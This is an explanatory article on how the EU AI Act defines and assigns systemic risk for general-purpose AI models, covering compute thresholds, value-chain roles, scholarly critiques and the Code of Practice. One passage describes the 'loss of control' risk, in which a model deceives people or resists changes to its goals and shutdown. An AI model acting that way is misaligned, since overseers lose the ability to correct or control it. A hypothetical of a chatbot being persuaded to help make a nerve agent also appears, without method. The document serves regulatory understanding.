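# Systemic risk in the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and how it spreads to the software built on them

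## General-purpose models, the software built on them, and the law that covers both

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many kinds of software. The best-known examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The same model can translate a letter, write computer code and answer a question about a skin rash. A company can sell any of these services without having trained the model itself.

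The European Union regulates both the models and the software through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. Under the Act, the most capable models belong to a special class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models in this class have extra duties, because harm from such a model can spread through the many services that depend on it.

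### Training, and how to measure it

A model consists of a long list of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, which are called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answers more likely. This is called self-supervision, and nobody has to label the text because it already contains the answers. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, some arithmetic and much else that nobody set out to teach it.

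Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, to specialise it or change its behaviour. A developer might train a finished language model on clinical guidelines, for example, so that it answers as a doctor would expect. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets the Act's rules on models in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and it treats any later changes by the same developer, including fine-tuning, as work on the same model.

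Nearly all of this is arithmetic, so one can count it. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in all of its training. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than a total.

For a standard large language model (a "dense transformer", in the jargon) a short formula gives a good estimate:

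C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and roughly four more to calculate the corrections, which gives the factor of six. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

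The other common method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached. The European Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, or nearly 23 years on a single chip. The chips had a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes they ran at half of that, which gives a total of about 10^23 FLOP.

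### From the developer to the hospital

Suppose a company called Alder trains a large language model. Birch, a smaller firm, fine-tunes Alder's model on medical texts. Cedar builds a medical-advice app on Birch's version by adding a screen for entering symptoms, a set of standing instructions, a link to a database of medicines and a filter that blocks certain answers. A hospital buys the app for its nurses. This sequence, from the company that trains the model to the people who use the result, is called the value chain, and each organisation in it has a different legal role.

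Alder is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces the Act's definition, under which a provider is a person or body that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. Cedar is the provider of an AI system, and because it built someone else's general-purpose model into that system, it is also a downstream provider. The hospital is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. A patient who uses the same app at home is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

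Birch's position is the least settled. It is a downstream modifier, meaning that it changes another company's model, and it takes on a model provider's duties only if its changes are large enough. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning not to meet that threshold.

A company can be a model's provider even if another company trained it. Alder would still be the provider if it had paid a contractor to train the model and then sold it as its own, or if it uploaded the model to a public repository that another company runs. A provider based outside the EU, in California for example, has the same duties once its model is on the EU market, and must generally appoint a representative in the EU.

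A foreign developer can avoid a provider's obligations in one way, which shifts them to the customer. Suppose Alder supplies the model only outside Europe and clearly rules out its use on the EU market, but Cedar builds it into a European product anyway. On the European Commission's reading, Cedar then counts as the provider of the model too. That would be awkward for a small app company, which would have to document a training run it took no part in.

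A model can pass down this chain in four ways, which differ mainly in who ends up holding the weights. With an application programming interface, or API, the model stays on Alder's computers, and Cedar's software sends it questions over the internet and receives the answers. With downloadable weights, Birch gets a copy of the model, which it can run, alter and pass on (as far as the licence allows), and Alder has no practical way to recall that copy. With a cloud service, a customer rents the model in a data centre along with other computing services. The model can also be built into a finished product that people use directly, such as a chatbot on a website or an app on a phone.

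All of these routes count as placing the model on the market when they first make it available in the EU, as do less common ones such as supplying a physical copy or installing the model on the customer's own machines. The European Commission also counts models that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to decide on loans would probably be covered.

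### Models and systems

The law treats what Alder makes and what Cedar makes as different objects, although people commonly call both "AI". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. A model is a component of such a system, and often needs only an interface to become one. The Act covers AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, without needing a separate category for them. According to the Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, since it usually has an interface, is also an AI system.

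The distinction matters because the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, explains. The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, sorted AI by level of risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

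The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems, with examples. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. The next level, high risk, includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The remaining levels are limited risk and minimal or no risk. The level that applies to Cedar's app depends on what Cedar offers it for. An app that counts as a medical device could well be high-risk, while one that only tells patients which department to visit might not be.

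Alder's duties do not depend on any single use of its model, and they come in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies such as Cedar, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

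If Alder puts its own model into its own chatbot, it is the provider of both, and both sets of rules apply to it.

### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other software. It excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. The definition contains no number and gives a company little help in working out whether it has legal duties.

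Under the European Commission's indicative test, a model is likely to be general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The test includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output. Generating images and video is narrower, but the Commission considers it flexible enough to qualify.

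Training compute is a first filter, but the legal question is whether a model is general. A model trained on a broad range of internet text using 10^24 FLOP passes both parts of the test, and the breadth of that data also suggests generality, so it is very likely a general-purpose model. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP also generates text and has ten times the necessary compute, but it is not a general-purpose model because it does only transcription well. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model if it turns out to be competent at many tasks.

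The figure of 10^23 is based on a recital of the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general enough. The European Commission preferred compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It set the threshold at roughly the amount of compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters.

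The compute threshold only loosely matches the recital's figure of a billion parameters. Among the eight models that the Commission used as a check, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. Another, with only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceeds it. Going by parameters, one would expect the opposite. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and leaves open using benchmarks later.

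This figure is easily confused with the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, which is a hundred times higher. The higher figure is set in the Act, while the lower one comes from guidelines that do not bind providers and that the Commission can revise. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, so developers have good reason to calculate how much compute their training used.

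### When the rules apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignored its duties between those dates was breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it.

Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Later work on a model by the same developer counts as part of that model's lifecycle, so a 2026 update built on an older pre-training run would seem to keep the 2027 date, even under a new name.

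In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals attribute the change to delays in the technical standards for high-risk systems and in the national arrangements for supervising them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028.

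The amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe also notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The companies at the two ends of the invented chain therefore face different deadlines. If Alder launched its model in the autumn of 2025, its duties have applied since launch, and the Commission can now fine it if it breaches them. If Cedar's app is a high-risk medical device, Cedar has until August 2028 to meet the requirements for such systems.

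## What the EU means by systemic risk

Alder owes the heavier duties only if its model carries systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the AI Act, quoted here from *Article 3 Definitions*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models that has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

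The Act also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A small chance of a catastrophe can therefore qualify, and regulators need not wait for the harm to happen.

### Specific to the most capable models

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models. This excludes harms that an ordinary model could cause just as easily. For example, almost any language model can write a convincing spam email, so spam is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, however common it is.

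How much the phrase excludes depends on the meaning of "specific". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three readings. Under the strictest, a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, counts only if less capable models don't pose it at all. Very few risks would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, though less well.

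On a more moderate reading, only the level of risk has to be specific. An old chatbot might repeat what a textbook says about a virus, while a frontier model might help a novice past the steps where novices usually fail. Both carry some biological risk, but the frontier model's is markedly higher, which would make it specific.

On the loosest reading, frontier models need only have the capability in question, even if many other models have it too. The ability to produce text would then be enough, so nearly every fault of a language model could count as a systemic risk.

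Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading, but they conclude that the moderate one is the law. The moderate reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a matter of degree. It also fits Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. And the European Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as more than the ordinary ability to generate text.

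Oddly, under the moderate reading, a risk is not systemic if it is equally high in old and new models, however high it is. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are the most familiar fault of these models, but they tend to become rarer as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a comparison of two older OpenAI models in which the rate fell from 40% with GPT-3.5 to 29% with GPT-4. This makes it hard to call hallucinations specific to the best models. The remaining argument for doing so is that a better model's errors are more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues think this provides a narrow basis at best.

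### An impact on the market, and a way to spread

"Union market" looks out of place in a definition that also covers public health and fundamental rights. The phrase probably comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the sake of its internal market. If the phrase meant only commerce, a model that helped rig an election would pose a systemic risk only if it also disrupted trade.

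The definition can also be read more broadly. It allows the market impact to be "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, and Article 1, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces, includes the protection of health, safety, democracy and the rule of law among the Act's purposes. Hacker and colleagues argue from this that rights are part of how EU law constitutes the market, so serious harm to rights is an impact on the market. They admit that the wording does not settle the point, and they would delete the phrase about market impact. Even on the broad reading, that phrase excludes small harms and harms that never touch the EU.

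The definition of systemic risk treats reach and harmful effects as alternatives, joined by "or". Reach concerns how many people and businesses depend on a model. Harmful effects concern how bad the consequences could be, so even a model with a handful of customers could meet that condition. The words about reach don't mention harm, so the requirement of harm has to come from the definition of risk.

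The clause on propagation adds that a model's faults can spread to the products built on it. If Alder's model tends to confuse two medicines, Birch's version may do the same, and Cedar's app may pass the error on to the hospital. The clause excludes faults that arise in a downstream product and stay there. If Cedar loads an out-of-date database of medicines into its app, patients may be harmed, but the fault is Cedar's and no other service built on Alder's model will have it.

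### Earlier uses, in banking and online platforms

Economists worried about systemic risk in banks long before lawyers applied the term to software. When one bank fails, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some may then fail to pay their own lenders. Depositors who hear of the trouble also withdraw their savings from sound banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, an EU regulation defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Hacker and colleagues also quote a widely used definition by the finance scholars Kaufman and Scott, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to its parts.

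In this tradition, the danger comes mainly from connections. A mid-sized bank can do great damage if enough others depend on it. The AI Act starts instead with the abilities of a single model, which Hacker and colleagues argue contradicts decades of research. They point out that a small model deeply embedded in critical infrastructure could matter more than a large one that society hardly uses. The Act's clause on propagation does cover connections, but only those that run from the model down to its users.

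Failures also spread differently. Suppose Cedar's medical app and a bank's chatbot both run on Alder's model. Neither owes the other money, and a fault in one does not cause a fault in the other. They fail together because the model they share fails in both. This is correlated failure, in which many services fail at the same time, or on the same cases, because they share a cause. Finance has a version of this too. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a critique of the concept of systemic risk by a legal scholar at Stockholm University, gives more of Kaufman and Scott's definition, which goes on to name correlations among the parts as the evidence of systemic risk.

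According to Carey, financial systemic risk arises inside the system, while much of the risk from AI models comes from their contact with the society around them. But Hacker and colleagues find that the finance literature also allows for shocks from outside, so the distinction is less sharp than he suggests. The larger difference is that financial regulators oversee institutions they can list and have past crises to study, whereas the AI Act covers harms to "society as a whole", most of which have not happened yet.

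The EU had already broadened the term in the Digital Services Act of 2022, its law on online services. That law applies its rules on systemic risk to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. It lists four areas of risk these companies must assess, but doesn't define systemic risk. The areas are illegal content; fundamental rights; elections, civic debate and public security; and a group that covers public health, minors, gender-based violence and people's physical and mental well-being.

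A platform spreads harm from user to user, as when a false rumour passes through a social network. Hacker and colleagues call this "horizontal" spread and contrast it with the "vertical" spread of a model's faults into the products built on it. They think the older law handles systemic risk better. It does not require a platform to be among the most advanced, so an ageing social network stays covered as long as people use it. It also does not require a market impact, although it rests on the same treaty article.

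The two laws overlap when a platform builds a general-purpose model into its service. A recital of the AI Act then presumes that the company's work under the Digital Services Act fulfills the corresponding AI Act obligations, unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

Systemic risk came into the AI Act late. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by its uses, but ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of 2022, could do homework, write code and discuss symptoms, so it had no single use to classify. In the 2023 negotiations, lawmakers turned to what they first called "foundation models" or "frontier models" and, in the final text, "general-purpose AI models". They adopted systemic risk as the test for which of these models should carry additional obligations. Carey writes that the episode nearly derailed the Act and that lawmakers adopted the concept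 hastily.

### How the Code of Practice makes the definition usable

The *Code of Practice* (2025) turns the definition into a procedure, which Alder's engineers would need to know what to test. The Code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than a thousand stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

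An appendix to that chapter lists three "essential characteristics", which repeat the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and the impact can propagate at scale across the value chain. The *Code of Practice* then adds six "contributing characteristics", which the Act's definition does not contain:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities, or emerges only at the frontier.
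- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can compound or cascade, setting off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A small number of people or events can trigger it, with effects out of all proportion to their number.

A provider uses these six characteristics to judge candidate risks. The Code sets no minimum number and assigns no weights, so two companies could reach different answers about the same risk. Sudden disasters also tend to have more of the characteristics than slow harms do. A disease that spreads from a laboratory has nearly all six. Unfair treatment of job applicants has fewer, because it builds up slowly and needs no small group to set it off, though it may affect more people over the years.

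A signatory first compiles its own list of risks, drawing on five broad types that follow the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to privacy, the environment, non-human welfare and the concentration of power. The signatory then adds four risks named in the Code, which it must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its account of the chapter.

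The first of the four risks is that a model enables attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The second, loss of control, means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals. The third, cyber offence, covers large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. The fourth, harmful manipulation, means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

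For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code's test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they can do. Both are comparisons with what those actors could do without the model. This supports the moderate reading of "specific", under which a frontier model must add significantly to a risk but need not be its only source.

The four named risks cover less than the Act itself, whose Recital 110 also mentions harmful bias and discrimination, harm to privacy and the spread of illegal content. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination, which are more likely to occur now but whose costs providers would find harder to calculate. In the resulting compromise, discrimination appears among the examples of risks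 to consider and among the possible sources of systemic risk, but it is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap and doubt that providers will give such risks much attention.

Even the four risks are hard to measure. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, reports that the safety benchmarks for them are still in development.

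### Four test cases

A weak model can cause serious harm without meeting the EU's definition of systemic risk. Suppose a small model, well behind the best, answers questions inside a messaging app with hundreds of millions of users, and it sometimes gives the wrong date for an election. The effect on public life could be serious, and the error can also spread down the value chain if other companies have built the model into their own apps. But the model does not match the most advanced ones, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires.

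Popularity alone is probably not enough for a model to present systemic risk under Article 3(65), although one sentence in the Act suggests otherwise. According to that sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which would include the messaging app's model. But a recital helps to interpret an article and cannot override it, and the same recital says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Article 51, whose own wording is disputed, may give the Commission another way to reach such a model. If the app counts as a very large platform, the Digital Services Act would apply in any case.

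A very capable model could meet the EU's definition of systemic risk even if it has few users. The European Commission's FAQ describes the models that could pose systemic risks as powerful and widely used. Suppose Alder licenses its best model to only forty research laboratories. The model lacks reach, but the definition also covers foreseeable harm, so it could still apply if the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The clause on propagation requires only that the risk can spread, and it could if Alder widened access or a thief copied the weights.

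Only the significance of the impact is in doubt. Having just forty vetted customers makes misuse less likely but no less severe, and risk depends on both likelihood and severity. Much would depend on how well Alder guards the weights, which is why the Code lists vulnerability to theft among the sources of systemic risk. A model with few users and no dangerous abilities would be a much weaker candidate, even if it topped every general benchmark.

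**A biased model inside many recruitment tools.** Here Alder's model gives slightly lower ratings to applicants with foreign-sounding names, and sixty companies build recruitment software on it. This case fits the clause on propagation best. Discrimination affects a fundamental right, and Hacker and colleagues argue that it also has an economic effect, because biased hiring keeps workers out of jobs that suit them.

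The difficulty is again the link to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues review mixed evidence: training with feedback can reduce some explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias, which appears in associations rather than open statements, seems to increase with size in some model families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination does count as a systemic risk, partly because companies deploy the most advanced models more widely and users trust them more. This is the weakest step in their argument, because wide deployment is a matter of reach rather than capability, and a mediocre model in the same sixty tools might discriminate just as much. The case remains in doubt, though recruitment software is also high-risk under the Act's rules for systems, so the sixty companies will have their own duties.

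**One person misuses a model directly.** A man working alone persuades Alder's own chatbot to help him make a nerve agent. If older models would have been much less help, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the possible deaths count as the impact. But nothing has passed through Birch's version, Cedar's app or any other company's product, so it is unclear what has "propagated" across the value chain.

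### Does direct misuse fit the definition?

Read literally, the clause on propagation seems to exclude the danger that the Code names first. A poison spreads through air or water, and its victims may have no connection with the software industry. The Code's wording fits this danger slightly less well than the Act's, because the Code requires that the *impact* can propagate across the value chain, whereas the Act can be read to mean that the risk can.

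The best reply is that a model's potential for misuse spreads to the products built on it. If Alder's model can help with a nerve agent, so can every product that runs on it, unless the product's maker has blocked such requests. Someone banned from Alder's chatbot could try a dozen others that run on the same model. The Act's definitions also allow a very short chain. Under Article 3(68), a company that builds its own model into its own system counts as a downstream provider, so Alder's chatbot is a downstream product. Recital 110 expressly mentions intentional misuse and chemical weapons, so lawmakers are unlikely to have meant to exclude them.

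A court that considered the law's purpose as well as its wording would probably accept this. The clause would then exclude very little, since almost any model on sale has a chain of this kind. The case is harder if Alder loses control of a new model inside its own laboratory, before anyone else has access, because there is no product or customer yet. Recital 110 says that systemic risks can arise along the entire lifecycle of a model, but it does not explain how such a risk would propagate across a value chain that does not exist yet.

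### A standard that moves with the best models

Suppose Alder's model was the best on the market when it came out, and two years later five rivals have overtaken it. The hospital still uses it, and it still makes the same mistakes. But it no longer matches the most advanced models, which is the test in Article 3(64). A model can therefore stop counting as a systemic risk even though neither the model nor its use has changed, which Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". They add that if progress stalled and many models became equally capable, it would be unclear which were the most advanced.

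Carey finds the definition recursive because, in his paraphrase, high-impact capabilities are those that are higher than what they are now. He overstates this a little, since a model that merely equals the best also qualifies, but his objection is partly right. The definition compares models with one another without naming any dangerous ability, so the best model always qualifies by matching itself. Under this definition, some model would have had high-impact capabilities even in 2019, when the best language models struggled to write a coherent page.

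The rest of Article 3(65) addresses the circularity. High-impact capabilities alone do not make a systemic risk. The definition also requires a significant impact, so a harmless model would not meet it even if it were the most capable in the world.

One reason to let the standard move is that restricting Alder's model does little to stop a would-be poisoner if anyone can download an equally capable one. The Code's security rules follow this logic by exempting a model if a more capable one is publicly available for download. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would keep the standard from moving, but it would need constant revision as researchers learned what models could do.

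This defence works better for misuse than for mistakes. A criminal will switch to the newest model, so the older one adds less and less to the danger. A hospital may keep the older model for years, and that model's errors harm patients whatever a rival's model can do. Hacker and colleagues propose separating two questions that the Act combines. The law would first define systemic risk without mentioning the frontier, and would then specify which providers have duties, using limits such as training compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Lawmakers could still restrict the duties to a few companies, to spare small firms or save the regulator's time, without implying that other models cannot cause systemic harm.

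### Carey's argument that the Act makes uncertainty into law

Carey also argues that lawmakers did not know what harm general-purpose models would do, and used "systemic risk" as a placeholder for what they didn't know. The term let them legislate while putting off the decision about what exactly to prevent. Duties and penalties now depend on a legal category that still contains that uncertainty.

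Carey uses an example from EU fisheries law. The EU regulated the mesh of fishing nets on the theory that sparing small fish would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this, because taking the large fish removed the ones most likely to breed large offspring. The law had turned a provisional scientific belief into a rule. The science of AI models is even younger, and authorities and companies will have to seek out, and partly create, the expertise that the law relies on. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he calls the resulting thresholds "empty" because they don't specify which risks the law is meant to prevent.

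Carey argues that if the Act leaves open what counts as systemic risk, others have to decide, which gives power to the companies that build the models. They have the most expertise, take part in drafting the Code and then carry out the assessments. He expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure over those that raise questions of principle, and he points to the Code's third draft, which had moved fundamental rights into a list of risks for "potential consideration".

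He also finds a gap in the rules between models and systems. A model does nothing until someone puts it into a product, so any systemic harm will occur through a system. But if Cedar's app falls outside the high-risk category, Cedar has few duties, even when a risk in Alder's model causes harm through that app.

Carey accepts that general-purpose models need regulation and that regulators cannot wait until they understand every danger, and the best reply starts there. A law written under those conditions has to leave something open. If lawmakers had listed only the dangers they knew of in 2023, the list would have become outdated. A duty to investigate is a reasonable response to ignorance, because it makes the companies best placed to find the dangers look for them and report what they find. Even Luhmann, whom Carey quotes in a footnote, allowed that where the law has to use such formulas,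 "technically informed arbitrariness" is not the worst solution.

The final Code also weakens the criticism that the EU's definition of systemic risk is empty. It names four risks, describes each and requires signatories to assess them, so a provider that follows it knows at least part of what the law is meant to prevent. Independent experts wrote the Code and consulted many groups, of which model providers were only one.

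Carey's prediction about fundamental rights has held up better. The final text restores risks to these rights as one of the five types that providers must consider, but the four named risks mention these rights only under harmful manipulation. The provider still makes the first judgement about whether any other risk is systemic, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Carey offers no easy remedy for the blind spot. He writes that heavier duties on companies such as Cedar might contain the harm where it occurs, but could overburden small firms and divide the work of managing a risk among many parties.

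## How a model is placed in the systemic-risk class

A model usually enters the EU's systemic-risk class because of how much compute its training used, although the definition of systemic risk leaves much to judgement. The European Commission's official online copy of the rule, *Article 51*, sets out two routes. The ordinary route is for models with high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act presumes a model has once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the other, the Commission designates a model whose capabilities or impact it judges equivalent, even if training used far less compute.

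Alder can try to rebut the presumption if its model is above the line, but a model below the line is not presumed to fall outside the class. Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the figure when technical progress makes this necessary, and to add benchmarks and other indicators. It would do this by delegated act, a measure that changes technical parts of a law without a new law. The official text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus, still has 10^25. Recital 111, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities, and how good an approximation it is remains a separate dispute.

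A test based on compute can miss capable models that were trained efficiently. If Alder used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that equalled the best on the market, the model would have high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them and so belong to the class. But the European Commission's guidelines recognise only compute figures as triggers for notification until a delegated act adds others. Alder would have all the duties of a provider in the class but no clear duty to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model itself.

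### Estimating the total

Developers can use any method to estimate their compute. The guidelines describe two, both of which appeared earlier in outline. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of one chip and U utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reached. For Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures, ten thousand chips perform about 4.9 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations after roughly two million seconds, or 23 days. At 40% utilisation the same run would take 29 days, so a developer that guesses U can misjudge the date by about six days. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

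The second method is the earlier formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D. Training a model with 400 billion parameters (P) on 15 trillion tokens (D) takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the threshold, and would take the ten thousand chips 84 days. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, entering the full parameter count would overstate the total. Their developers can instead count the operations in one pass through the model and multiply by the number of passes.

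The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly believes it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This margin does not change the result for the model with 400 billion parameters, because even the low end of its range, 2.5 × 10^25, is well over the threshold. It matters for a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines do not lower the threshold to allow for this, so the developer need not notify the Commission yet, but it must record its assumptions and keep tracking the total.

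Every operation counts the same, whatever its numerical precision. Developers use less precise numbers to save time and money, because chips can work faster with them, but this does not reduce the count.

### What goes into the count

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. To test for systemic risk, a provider has to count the cumulative amount, which as a general rule includes all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A model could therefore have a larger total for the 10^25 test than for the 10^23 test.

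The biggest addition is usually synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generates for use in training.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
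| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Research that helped only by teaching the developers something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If Alder has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because Alder had to generate them all to pick the best. But if Alder runs an experiment in generating data and discards all the results as useless, none of it counts, because the experiment added nothing directly to the model, even if it taught Alder's engineers something. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer that collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote.

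The exemption for distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the parent), is probably the most generous. If Alder uses the 400-billion-parameter model as the parent, it might have it write two trillion tokens, keep them private, and train a 30-billion-parameter student on those tokens and eight trillion others. Writing the tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, and training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent aren't counted, so the total is 3.4 × 10^24, a third of the threshold, even though the student may have picked up much of what the parent can do.

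Another passage in the guidelines could still place the student in the systemic-risk class. The Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the student is a later stage of the parent, it is already in the class regardless of its own compute total, but if it is a new model, it falls well below the threshold. The Commission doesn't say which reading is right.

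### Telling the Commission

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the duty can arise before the model meets the requirement because training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance.

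The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If Alder finalized its plans on the day it switched on its ten thousand chips, its notification would be due on day 14, nine days before the run passed 10^25. If it had finalized them a month earlier, the deadline would have passed before training began.

The notification must give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider reached it, including any approximations. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep track of its compute throughout the model's life. Suppose Alder uses 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and fine-tuning, then another 1.5 × 10^24 a year after launch to improve the model's reasoning. The total is now 1.07 × 10^25, and on the Commission's reading Alder must notify. Alder might object that Recital 111 refers to work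 done "prior to deployment", but the Commission's reading makes more sense in practice, since otherwise a developer could release a model early and do the rest of the training afterwards.

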